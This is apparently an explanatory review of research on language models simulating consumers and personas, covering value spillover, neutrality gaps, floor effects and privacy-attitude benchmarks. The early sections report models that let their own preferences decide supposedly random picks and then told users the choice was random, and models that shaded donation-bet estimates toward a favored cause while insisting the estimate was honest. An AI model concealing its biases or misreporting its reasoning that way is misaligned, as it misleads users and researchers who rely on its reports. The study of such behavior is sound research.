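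The clock worked less well than the coin because the models often chose the rule after seeing the reading. It should have worked as well if they had decided in advance that an even reading meant the first activity and an odd one the second. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it used a rule in which an even number meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that selected the mountain.

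A model might also steer people away from a nightclub out of misplaced concern for their welfare rather than because of its own preferences. To test this, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity was for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings were close to the models' own preferences, so the researchers calculated how well each set predicted the choices when the other was held constant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro without a tool, preferences still predicted the choices (0.39), but welfare ratings hardly did (0.03). Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. For GPT-5.5, both predicted the choices, and for Claude Opus 4.8, welfare ratings predicted them better than preferences did (0.35 against 0.14). Concern for the user may therefore explain some of the bias, particularly in Opus 4.8.

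The correlations measure how closely choices followed preferences, but not how much preferences changed the odds of a choice. They also cover all 100 activities together. The low-rated ones tended to be polarizing, risky or expensive, so much of the bias may come from pairs such as a hike and a bear hunt. A *neutral choice task* would be more like choosing between the observatory and the ramen, and the overall correlation doesn't show how large the bias is for such pairs. The experiment shows that a model's preferences can affect a small choice despite instructions, but the models answered as themselves, so it doesn't show that this also happens when a model plays a persona.

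### How often the models disclosed the bias

One pick can't reveal a bias, because a fair coin also lands on the preferred activity half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore estimated the share of biased runs from the overall pattern:

share of biased runs = 2 × (share of runs in which the preferred activity won − 0.5)

If the preferred activity won 70 percent of the time, for example, the estimate would be 40 percent. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorted the reasoning that each model produced before answering into categories. In some runs, the model wrote that a preference had decided the pick. In others, it wrote that a language model can't be truly random but tried anyway. In the rest, it presented the pick as random or didn't explain it. When matching runs to the estimated share of bias, Betley and colleagues counted the most open ones first, so their figures for concealment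 are minimums.

The models rarely admitted the bias in their reasoning, and even less often in their replies to the user. In many cases a model chose an activity in its reasoning because it preferred that activity, then told the friends that the choice was random. A researcher who reads only a simulated consumer's final answers could miss a preference in the same way.

Another task, the Donation Bet, tested moral preferences more directly. The user asked for an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median answer to the plain question, so an unbiased model's estimate would send the donation to the good cause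 about half the time.

The study's general method is to change a feature of the prompt that should make no difference, run each version many times, and compare the answers. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side of the threshold that favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time. The Claude models often revised their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while repeating that their estimate was honest. Gemini and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 more often said openly that they were aiming to help the good cause.

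The bias was at or near its highest even in a version where the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 meters naked.

Leakage also affected advice. When a user asked for research on whether to take a less interesting job, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs meaningful in 50 percent of runs if the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15 percent if the user already worked at Anthropic and was thinking of leaving. A shopping assistant could similarly influence a customer by choosing which facts to mention.

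Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse, although they first tried the activities task on GPT-5.4. A model can also score low because it doesn't hold the value in question and so has nothing to leak. They could read only summaries of most closed models' reasoning, and the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 in the Donation Bet was even less open than the summaries. They generally found less bias in newer models, so the July figures may overstate the problem in models released since.

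### What the developers' guidelines say

Betley and colleagues suggest that leakage may be a side effect of behavior that developers want. Developers train models to set aside some instructions, for example by refusing harmful requests or raising safety concerns the user would rather not hear. A model might do the same in a choice where nobody needs protecting. That could explain why a model steers friends away from a nightclub, but not why it then calls the choice random.

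Differences between developers may also matter. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, favors "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority to "maximize steerability and control for users and developers". Betley and colleagues suggest that the first approach gives a model broad values that can carry over into a role, while the second puts more weight on doing what the user asked.

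Their own results support this only in part. Claude was much more biased than GPT in the Donation Bet, but GPT-5.5 followed its preferences more closely than either Claude model when choosing activities without a tool.

Anthropic does not appear to intend for Claude's own values to leak into the roles it plays. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats honesty as one of Claude's most important values and says Claude should not favor Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. These passages cover Claude's conduct as an assistant, and they don't specify how it should handle its values when a researcher asks it to play a consumer, or when it has an opinion that nobody requested.

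### What a persona changes

A model assigned a persona doesn't always express that persona's values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each persona had demographic details, a communication style and a position on each of two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and participation. The simulated people then discussed topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers.

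Another model judged which values each persona expressed in its first two conversations. By the strict standard, which required a clear lean in the assigned direction, GPT-4o was faithful to 44.2 percent of its personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 44.6 percent and the small Gemma 4 E4B to 32.1 percent. Only 1.9 to 6.4 percent of personas drifted in later conversations from the values they first expressed, so a researcher who checks only that a persona stays consistent would miss most of these failures.

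The errors weren't all in a liberal direction. In the most common shift, people with traditional values moved from a middling position on security to a strong emphasis on it. People with both traditional and survival values made up 10.3 percent of the original sample, but 18.4 percent of the final one with GPT-4o and 39.2 percent with Gemma. The topics may have contributed, since many concerned jobs, prices or benefits, where people naturally talk about security. Either way, a model's political leaning in a survey is a poor guide to what it will add to every persona.

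When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and kept the assigned values, strict faithfulness rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68.3 percent for Gemini. They conclude that demographic details can interfere with the values. But part of the improvement may come from the choice of personas. The second test used 82 personas spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, whereas the full sample contained many people with middling positions. Personas with a definite position were easier for the models to express, so the second test was probably easier even apart from the missing demographic details.

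The idea still fits the payment-app survey, in which GPT-4o produced more privacy fundamentalists after Takahashi and Park added income and education to the persona. Adding detail to a persona reduces the influence of the model's defaults only if the detail is relevant to the choice, and a relevant trait may also affect choices it was never meant to.

Other instructions can also interfere with the persona. Atif and colleagues found that personas with a persuasive style were much more likely to depart from their assigned values. For GPT-4o, the odds were about five times as high. They suspect that a request to persuade brings out a general way of arguing that the model learned in training.

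Some personas contain no values. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) set up debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant whose shortest persona was "You are Sam, an American." The debates covered abortion, gun laws, immigration and a polluting factory. After each turn, a separate model scored the speaker's position from 1 to 7. The neutral participant usually ended up closer to the Democrat, and the Republican drifted toward the other two.

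Sam's opinions varied by topic. With the model Llama 3.2, Sam stayed in the middle on abortion but sided clearly with the Democrat on immigration. Bandaru and colleagues attributed the general pattern to biases in the models. But they didn't compare Sam with real Americans, who may not be midway between the parties on these questions either. The opponents' arguments could also have influenced Sam, and the order of speakers affected the scores in three of the four debates. The models were small and are now outdated.

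Bandaru and colleagues also had GPT-4 write longer personas, with a personal history, core beliefs and trusted news sources. A model's defaults can enter at this stage too. If one model writes the personas and another plays them, the descriptions can already include beliefs that the researcher never chose.

The shopping evidence suggests influences other than politics. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four AI agents on copies of well-known websites, with 14 tasks that included buying milk, shoes and headphones. In some runs the instructions named a value or preference, such as tradition or a vegan diet, and in others they gave only the task.

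When given only the task, the agents favored low prices and popular products, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe as frugality and conformity. On a scale from the cheapest option (0) to the most expensive (100), the headphones they bought averaged 9, the milk 28 and the shoes 42. When prices were unclear, the agents often relied on customer ratings.

This evidence is thin. The 55 usable runs without a stated value were spread over 14 tasks and four agents, leaving only about four runs for each of the three products. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also had no human shoppers for comparison, and many people buy cheap milk with good reviews too. Still, these are the only results described here in which current-style agents made ordinary purchases without any guidance on values, and no moral objection stood out. For many products, a model may simply default to whatever is cheap and well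 reviewed. A video doorbell is more likely to draw a moral objection because it is already controversial.

Stated values didn't fully control the agents' behavior either. When asked to buy headphones for a frugal person, they consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and then described the choice as frugal, even when a comparable pair without a badge cost less.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

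Training text, post-training and the wording of the prompt could each account for the bus driver's objection to cameras. A researcher could separate their effects by giving the base and post-trained versions of the same model the same choice between doorbells. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so both versions should continue the same piece of text, such as a shop's record of a customer's visit. The researcher would repeat this with many wordings and with the products in both orders.

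If the base version refused the video doorbell as often as the post-trained one, the training text would be enough to explain the refusals. If only the post-trained version refused, post-training would be responsible. If refusals in both versions came and went with small changes in wording, that would suggest that the prompt was the cause. Under the route described at the start of this section, the base version would often mention surveillance but still buy the doorbell at a normal rate, while the post-trained version would refuse it because of the same association.

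The comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues comes closest to this, but it used policy questions and three older models. An outside researcher could run the doorbell version only on models whose developers have released the base model.

That experiment wouldn't show whether the model was acting on its own preference or misjudging bus drivers. To find out, the researcher could adapt the method Betley and colleagues used for welfare ratings. In separate conversations, the model would rate how much it likes each of many products, estimate what share of bus drivers would buy them, and make the choices as a bus driver. If its own ratings still predicted the choices after accounting for its estimates, its preferences would be influencing the role. If the estimates explained the choices, the problem would be a mistaken picture of bus drivers, which the researcher could check against real sales figures.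 The model's preferences may also affect its estimates, so this test could miss some of their influence.

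## How one trait in a persona spreads to unrelated choices

A position can also enter a choice through the persona. Suppose the bus driver's description adds that he votes for a progressive party. The model should then give progressive answers on taxes or immigration, but it might also have him refuse the video doorbell and pick the oat milk. The researcher supplied the politics, but the model wrongly applies them to choices where most progressive voters wouldn't. This still counts as value spillover, because voting for a progressive party doesn't imply a preference about doorbells.

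The most thorough test uses attitudes to risk and tastes in color, neither of which is moral or political. It shows how one trait in a persona can change an unrelated choice.

### A related question and an unrelated one

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described two users to a model. When the expected result is the same, one user prefers variable outcomes and the other prefers stable ones. The model answered two separate questions for each user. The related question offered two sales regions with the same expected volume, one variable and one steady. The unrelated question offered two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and one muted pewter.

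Changing the user's attitude to risk should change the choice of region but not the choice of phone case. An unchanged phone case alone can't show that the persona is working properly, because a model that ignored the description altogether would also pick the same case for both users. Checking the region would identify such a model, because it would pick the same region for both users too.

With two options, the measure of spreading is simple:

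shift = | P(tangerine, risk-loving user) − P(tangerine, risk-averse user) |

Ren and colleagues counted it as a failure if the share of choices going to a case shifted by more than 15 percentage points when the user's attitude to risk changed. The share didn't have to be half, even for a user without a color preference. For the related question, they required at least 90 percent of the persona's original effect to remain after they added a sentence about color.

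The three versions of the test differ in that added sentence. The first version leaves the color preference unstated. The second gives a direction, such as a strong preference for muted finishes, and the third states that the user has no consistent leaning.

### Results for unstated, directional and neutral preferences

Ren and colleagues tested eight models through commercial services without stating the preference, using 16 everyday choices such as a plain or vivid phone wallpaper. Adding a risk-seeking sentence to the persona raised the share of bold choices by 43 points on average. The increase was 10 points for Kimi K2.6, 38 for GPT-5.5 and 80 for Gemini 3 Flash. A cautious sentence had almost no effect, but the starting persona already described a cautious user who nearly always chose the plain option. When Ren and colleagues removed that description in a test of six downloadable models,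 the cautious sentence lowered the share of vivid colors by 10 to 46 points.

Some traits spread less than others. On style questions with a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 moved away from the middle in 99 percent of answers when given a risk-seeking persona, but in only 12 percent when given a punctual or detail-oriented one.

The main comparison of all three versions used five downloadable models, which let researchers read the exact probability of each answer. It also included a second pair of traits, patience and a taste for audible or near-silent products. The table gives the average shift in the unrelated choice, and its last column gives the share of 477 cases in which the shift exceeded 0.15 despite a stated lack of preference.

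| Model | Unstated | Muted or quiet preferred | Vivid or loud preferred | No preference | Failures with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 76.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 60.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 37.7% |

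Saying which way the persona's preference went almost eliminated the spreading, with failures in at most 3.6 percent of cases, but saying that it had no preference left much of the spreading in place. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. In 1,240 comparisons, the shift was large both when the preference was left unstated and when the persona was said to have none, and it went in the same direction in 1,237 of them. The neutral sentence had weakened the original association without removing it.

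The 477 cases reuse only 40 question texts, so they are less varied than 477 separate questions would be. But the gap also appeared on 160 new questions, with a smaller Qwen model replacing Qwen2.5. Between 51 and 81 percent of the new questions failed when the prompt stated no preference. All 40 questions about vivid and muted colors failed in every model. When the choice was between red and blue of equal intensity, failures ranged from none in OLMo 2 to 39 of 40 in Gemma 2, so some models seem to link risk to a color's intensity, while others also link it to a particular hue.

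On the related question, stating a direction weakened the persona's effect on risky choices. A stated taste for muted colors reduced that effect to 82 percent of its original size in Qwen3, and to 77 percent in OLMo 2 on the new questions, while the neutral sentence left it almost intact. For example, a risk-loving user who preferred pewter was less willing to take the variable sales region than one with no stated color preference.

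OLMo 2's results also show why a test needs both questions. When Ren and colleagues let the model answer that the user was indifferent, its average shift on color fell from 0.60 to 0.005, but 13 percent of the persona's effect remained on the related question. A researcher who had asked only about phone cases would have thought the problem was solved.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the spread. The sentence about risk began "In choices of this kind", which a model could take to include phone cases. For four of the five models, the prompts that stated a color preference or the lack of one also told the model to use the description wherever it was relevant. Removing that instruction made little difference. Adding a statement that attitudes to risk imply nothing about taste reduced the spread a lot in some models. Qwen3's average shift on color fell from 0.88 to 0.28, but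 Gemma 2's stayed above 0.9.

The neutral condition was tested only on fairly small models, several of them old by late-2026 standards. The eight commercial models had a looser test, where the profile included an instruction to infer ordinary, neutral everyday preferences. Average shifts still ranged from 5 to 37 points, though some of this may be sampling noise. GPT-5.5 had the smallest shifts, at 5 to 9 points.

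### Why the neutral sentence fails

Ren and colleagues also showed the models the same description and options but asked which preference the description stated. In 515 of 800 comparisons, a model answered with at least 90 percent accuracy and still changed its choice with the user's attitude to risk, so overlooking the neutral sentence does not explain the change. Asking a simulated participant to repeat its persona is therefore a weak check on what it will choose.

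Ren and colleagues selectively blocked *attention*, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier words as they process later ones. When they stopped the model from drawing directly on the sentence about risk while it processed the options, the color shift fell by 72 to 88 percent. Blocking the link between the neutral sentence and the sentence about risk did not reliably reduce the shift. This suggests that the attitude to risk influences the choice when the model compares the two phone cases.

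It also explains why stating a direction works. A stated preference for muted colors pushes the model so strongly toward pewter that the persona's attitude to risk can hardly change the result. The neutral sentence doesn't push the model this way. Blocking attention isn't a practical fix, because the persona's effect on the related question about risky choices depends on the same link. Fully blocking the link left only about 3 percent of that effect.

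### A brochure color that changes the result

Ren and colleagues then tested whether this spreading could distort an experiment about something else. In 60 investment decisions, a simulated investor chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the investor had no color preference and that the brochure colors were random. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of the investor's attitude to risk, defined as the difference in how often risk-loving and risk-averse investors chose the volatile fund.

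Averaged over the five models, this effect was 95.0 points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Without brochure colors it was 97.7 points. The gap between the two color pairings was 54 points in OLMo 2, 50 in Qwen3 and 26 in Gemma 2, but close to zero in Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

A consumer study could have the same problem. If a researcher compares adventurous and careful shoppers by offering them one drink in a bright can and another in a gray can, the estimated effect of personality will include the effect of the can colors. Swapping the colors and averaging the results helps only partly, since in four of the five models the averaged effect was still less than 90 percent of the effect without colors.

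### Personas that are irrelevant to the task

Irrelevant personas can also affect how well a model does a job. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) assigned three models 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The models then played a card game, planned household chores, gave commands to a computer, queried a database and shopped in a simulated online store.

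GPT-4o-mini's card-game score fell from 78.2 without a persona to 59.1 when it played a person from America. DeepSeek V3's score fell further, from 71.2 to 45.0, when it played a person from Africa. Some personas improved performance, as when DeepSeek V3's score on household chores rose from 86 to 92 when it played a Black or an Asian person.

Assigning a persona added a short exchange to the start of the conversation, which the no-persona baseline lacked. All six race and origin personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's card-game score, so part of the drop may come from the exchange itself. Comparing personas with each other avoids this problem. DeepSeek V3 scored 77.0 in the card game as a white person, 32 points more than as a person from Africa.

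The shopping scores changed by at most 3 points across the race and origin personas. But they only measured how well each purchase met a list of requirements the store gave the model. If the list left a shirt's color open, a model could choose a different color for each persona without lowering its score. The scores therefore suggest that these personas barely affect how well a model follows a shopping list, but they are weak evidence about whether the personas affect its taste.

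### Stances on soft drinks and seasons

A persona's stance can also have too little effect. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked simulated Americans to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three were deliberately trivial: Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi, beaches are better than mountains, and spring is better than fall. The other six covered topics from electric scooters to immigration. Some prompts stated the person's position on the topic or hinted at it, for example with a party affiliation, and others did neither. The simulated people then discussed the topic in pairs, and another model scored how much they agreed at the end, from 1 to 5.

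Pairs with opposite ratings should have disagreed, but their scores still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7 in the detailed results, which cover all nine topics for the small model Qwen2.5 7B. Fewer than 1 percent of all conversations scored below 3. Disagreement remained muted when the prompt hinted at a position. Seven small models from five families failed the corresponding statistical test.

That test is demanding because it assumes that people with opposite views disagree as strongly as people with identical views agree, which would put the average near 1.8. Real people are often polite when they disagree about Pepsi, and Mooney and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. Their finding about controversial topics doesn't depend on this assumption. Pairs with the same two ratings agreed to different degrees depending on how contentious the topic was, so the topic influenced the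 conversation beyond the stances the simulated people had expressed.

The format may partly explain the contrast with the phone cases. A forced choice turns a slight leaning into a definite pick, while a conversation lets a model agree with everyone. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, Qwen3's average shift on color fell from 0.97 to 0.26 once it could answer that the user was indifferent, though Gemma 2's stayed at 0.94. The same persona could therefore seem to hold firm preferences in a shopping task but yield easily in an interview.

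### Telling a realistic correlation from a caricature

One objection is that traits and tastes go together in real people too, so people who like risk may really buy more orange phone cases. Ren and colleagues themselves cite a 1986 study by Litle and Zuckerman that linked sensation seeking to musical preferences, and a 2012 study by Myszkowski and Storme that linked personality to how much consumers care about design.

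The objection is plausible when the prompt leaves the color preference unstated, since the model has to infer one and a trait is a reasonable clue. It is much less plausible when the prompt says that the user has no preference, because the researcher has already settled the question. The study by Ren and colleagues shows that models fail to hold a stated preference fixed, but because it collected no human answers, it can't show how much of the shift is unrealistic when the preference is unstated.

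To find that out, a researcher can ask people the same questions and compare the size of the difference:

exaggeration = (difference between simulated groups) / (difference between human groups)

A value of 1 means that the model reproduces the human correlation, and a value well above 1 means that the model greatly exaggerates it. In an invented example, 56 percent of risk-loving people and 48 percent of risk-averse people choose the tangerine case, a difference of 8 points. The simulated figures are 90 and 14 percent, a difference of 76 points. The model gets the direction right but exaggerates the difference by a factor of 9.5. If the two groups are equally large, the overall share is 52 percent in both the human and the simulated sample, so comparing overall shares would not reveal the error.

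The privacy labels in the payment-app survey are a real example, since they produced a gap between personas almost four times as large as the Dutch one.

The human groups must match the personas. A persona who "consistently prefers" variable outcomes resembles people at the far end of a risk questionnaire, so comparing it with everyone above the median would overstate how much the model exaggerates. The ratio also becomes unstable when the human difference, its denominator, is close to zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) instead divides a persona's effect by the human standard deviation. It also separates effects that human data support, such as those of a person's role, from unsupported ones, such as those of gender.

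Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, made a similar comparison with 1,186 real users of the social network X. They asked six models to reply to political posts that these users had answered during the 2024 US election. Each model received either an estimate of the user's political leaning or the user's biography and 30 earlier posts. For each emoji or hashtag, they then divided the share of simulated replies containing it by the share of human replies containing it.

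In DeepSeek's pro-Democratic replies, the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common as in human ones. Hashtags such as #MAGA were up to 10 to 15 times as common, while a few other partisan hashtags were slightly rarer than in human replies. Fewer than 4 percent of human replies contained any hashtag, so the ratio for any single hashtag may be based on very few human posts. The difference in overall emoji use is clearer, with about 12.5 percent of human replies containing an emoji, compared with more than 49 percent of Mistral's.

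More information about the user made some of this worse. For users with no clear leaning, DeepSeek wrote neutral replies 71 percent of the time when it had only the estimate, but 13 percent when it had their earlier posts. The posts were about politics, so the study measures how a relevant trait is exaggerated and doesn't show it spreading to an unrelated choice.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) includes questions closer to consumer choice. As personas included more subjective detail written by a model, they increasingly chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one without green features. They were also more likely to prefer the musical *La La Land* to the action film *Transformers*. The car question wasn't neutral because it mentioned the environment. The film question was closer to neutral, but the added detail could have introduced a model's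 own preferences as well as the traits it described.

Comparisons with human data are still uncommon. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that researchers should treat whether demographics determine too much of an answer as a basic question of validity. According to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), nobody had yet studied whether a persona's answers follow correlations found in human surveys or ones specific to the model. In its experiments, the best way to choose a persona's attributes was to pick those that correlate with the answer in human data. Asking a language model to choose them worked less well.

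## When the stance is the same in every condition: hidden effects and false precision

The doorbell comparison is fair as long as the simulated bus drivers object to surveillance equally strongly with and without the friend's recommendation. But even then, the objection can hide almost all of the recommendation's effect, as a simple choice rule shows.

### The doorbell example in numbers

Economists often describe a choice between two products with a logistic rule:

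P(video doorbell) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the appeal of the video doorbell minus the appeal of the plain one. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) explains that language models use a general form of this rule, called softmax, to turn their internal scores for possible next words into probabilities. This makes the rule a sensible starting point, though a model may not add up reasons for and against a product this neatly.

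In this invented example, the two doorbells start out equally appealing, the friend's recommendation adds 1 to x, and the objection to surveillance subtracts a fixed penalty. The last column gives the approximate number of runs per condition needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Surveillance penalty | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Effect | Runs needed |
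|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 70 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points | 230 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points | 1,500 |

The recommendation is equally strong in all three rows, multiplying the odds of choosing the video doorbell by about 2.7, but it changes the percentage less when the starting percentage is near zero. A small change in x changes the probability P by roughly P(1 − P) times its size, and P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 at an even start to less than 0.01 when the model almost never chooses the doorbell. This is a *floor effect*. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem near 100 percent. If the model strongly favored cameras and added 5 to x instead, the recommendation would raise choices only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent.

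In the doorbell experiment described at the start, 3 of 200 simulated bus drivers chose the video doorbell without the recommendation and 4 of 200 with it. The data are compatible with a recommendation that cuts the odds of choosing it by 70 percent and with one that multiplies them by six. Recommendations seem hardly to matter when the effect is measured in percentage points, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs only from about −2 to +3. Among buyers who start out evenly divided, the same range of odds would mean anything from a fall to 23 percent to a rise to 86 percent. The null result shows that a friend's advice doesn't overcome this objection, but it is very little evidence of how advice affects people who don't object.

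Reporting the effect in odds can help. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which uses a dataset of 140,000 product choices, measures the difference between a model's internal scores for a premium and a standard option. On that scale, the recommendation would have an effect of 1 in every row of the table. This works only if the objection acts like a fixed subtraction from that difference. If the model in effect follows a rule never to buy a camera, the recommendation has no effect on any scale, and a researcher who sees 200 refusals out of 200 can't tell which case applies.

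A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can see changes that don't show up in its final choices. Sun and Zhang give the example of a model that always picks the likelier of two diaper brands, Huggies and Pampers. If a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 1 to 49 percent, the model still picks Huggies, but a rise from 49 to 51 percent changes the pick. In their study of simulated demand, using the probabilities took about a twentieth of the computation that counting choices did. The advantage disappears if the choice is effectively settled before the model names a brand, which may happen when it writes out its reasoning first.

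### Floors and ceilings in published simulations

An early example of this problem is *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), which ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs of each. Park and colleagues couldn't analyze six of the studies because the model gave the same answer to a central question nearly every time. In one of the six, a customer buying a cheap item and an expensive one can get a fixed discount on one of them at a distant store. People are more willing to make the trip when the discount applies to the cheap item, and in a large replication their odds of going were about twice as high. GPT-3.5's answers varied too little to test for this effect.

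That result involved no moral position, and a unanimous answer need not reflect any position. In another of the studies, GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but as liberal in 99.3 percent when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options.

Models much more recent than GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, can also start too close to the maximum to show a full effect. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play groups of five people who each held some of the facts needed for a decision. In the human experiment, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned in discussion by 2.9 out of 30. The simulated groups mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so the largest possible increase was 2.76, slightly less than the human effect. The simulated effect was only 1.02, so the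 ceiling can't explain the whole shortfall.

Starting near zero doesn't always hide an effect either, because a strong enough manipulation can still change choices. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments from operations management, including one in which customers decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality that takes one to four weeks to arrive. In one condition nobody knows the quality, and in the other each customer has an even chance of knowing it, so a long wait suggests that informed customers have been buying. At a wait of three weeks, the share of uninformed customers who bought rose from 0.7 percent in the first condition to 89.1 percent in the second with DeepSeek-V3, and from 1.0 to 51.4 percent with Qwen 2.5 32B. The risk of missing an effect is therefore greatest for the modest effects that consumer researchers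 often study.

At a wait of one week, the same two models bought nearly 100 percent of the time in both conditions. People buy less at that wait when some customers are informed, because the short queue suggests that those customers stayed away. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models treated a short wait only as an advantage. Under the logistic rule, the short queue may also have counted against buying, but the models' preference for a short wait was so strong that the purchase rate barely changed.

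Equal ratings made the shopping agents much more sensitive to price, just as equal prices revealed the effect of the added lines in the tests by Cherep and colleagues.

### Blanket distrust in privacy experiments

SP-ABCBench offers the best evidence of a stance overwhelming a manipulation's effect. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) drew its 30 tests from 15 human studies of privacy and security. The tests can show how a general attitude affects a model's response to a specific cue. None of them is a *neutral choice task*, so distrust expressed in the answers is not by itself *value spillover*.

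Four tests compare answers to attitude questionnaires with published human answers. Another 15 check relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk, or whether age and income go with different security attitudes. The remaining 11 are experiments:

| What differs between conditions | What people did |
|---|---|
| Search results for batteries show sellers' privacy ratings, or don't | Paid extra for better privacy |
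| A survey invitation includes a long confidentiality promise, or doesn't | Agreed less often with the promise |
| The participant holds a $10 anonymous gift card or a $12 traceable one, and may swap | Tended to keep the card they had |
| Sensitive questions appear on a casual or a professional web page | Disclosed more on the casual page |
| A banner puts the share of others who admitted the behavior at 75 or 25 percent | Admitted more with the higher figure |
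| The 75 percent banner appears, or no banner does | Admitted more with the banner |
| A notice reports that an acquaintance viewed one's profile, or no notice appears | Restricted the profile more often after the notice |
| Ads are personalized or generic | Opened their settings more often after personalized ads |
| A sign-up page links to a privacy policy, or doesn't | Gave real information more often with the link |
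| A coupon service that tracks location mentions a privacy law, or doesn't | Signed up more often with the law |
| Participants can decide which answers to publish, or can't | Disclosed more with that control |

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each simulated participant had one of four kinds of persona. The simplest listed sex, age, education and income. For the other three, a model expanded this list into a short biography that was general, covered privacy and security attitudes, or was written for the particular test.

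Averaged over all 30 tests, the models scored between 50 and 64 out of 100. That sounds like a little over half right, but the scoring formula for the experiments gives a less favorable picture. It uses a ratio r, which is how many times as common a behavior was in the condition where people showed it more:

score = 50r if r is at most 1

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100) if r is above 1, up to a maximum of 100

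A model whose behavior never changed between conditions would have r = 1 and score 50. The median score on the experiments was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. So in about half of the 528 results (11 experiments, 12 models and four kinds of persona), the manipulation either made the behavior at most 15 percent more common or worked in the wrong direction. (The battery test measures willingness to pay instead, so this is approximate.)

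High scores can also mislead, because the formula ignores the size of the human effect. A score above 95 requires the behavior to be more than 63 times as common in one condition as in the other, which may greatly exaggerate the difference found in people. The appendix also appears to invert the ratio in the test of control over publication. It divides disclosure without control by disclosure with control, so a simulation that matched people would lose points.

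### The privacy policy that made no difference

The sign-up test shows the effect of a blanket attitude most clearly. Each simulated participant saw a picture of a website's sign-up page, with or without a visible link to a privacy policy, and chose whether to give real information or fake or partial information. Participants whose biographies described general privacy attitudes gave false information in 99 to 100 of 100 cases, whether or not the link was there. Participants whose biographies were written for the test gave false information in all 100 cases without the link, but in only 21 of 100 with it.

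A researcher who used only the first kind of biography would have concluded that privacy policies don't affect what people disclose. The simulated participants' explanations fit a floor effect. Those with general attitudes distrusted both pages equally, while the others cited the link as a reason to use their real names.

For the first kind of biography, the researchers asked a model to "describe this person's security and privacy attitudes, behaviors, and decisions", without specifying that the person should be distrustful. The model filled in the attitudes from a few demographic details. The second kind has a different weakness, because a model writing one for a test about privacy policies may include how the person reacts to them. Part of the drop from 100 to 21 could then already have been written into the persona.

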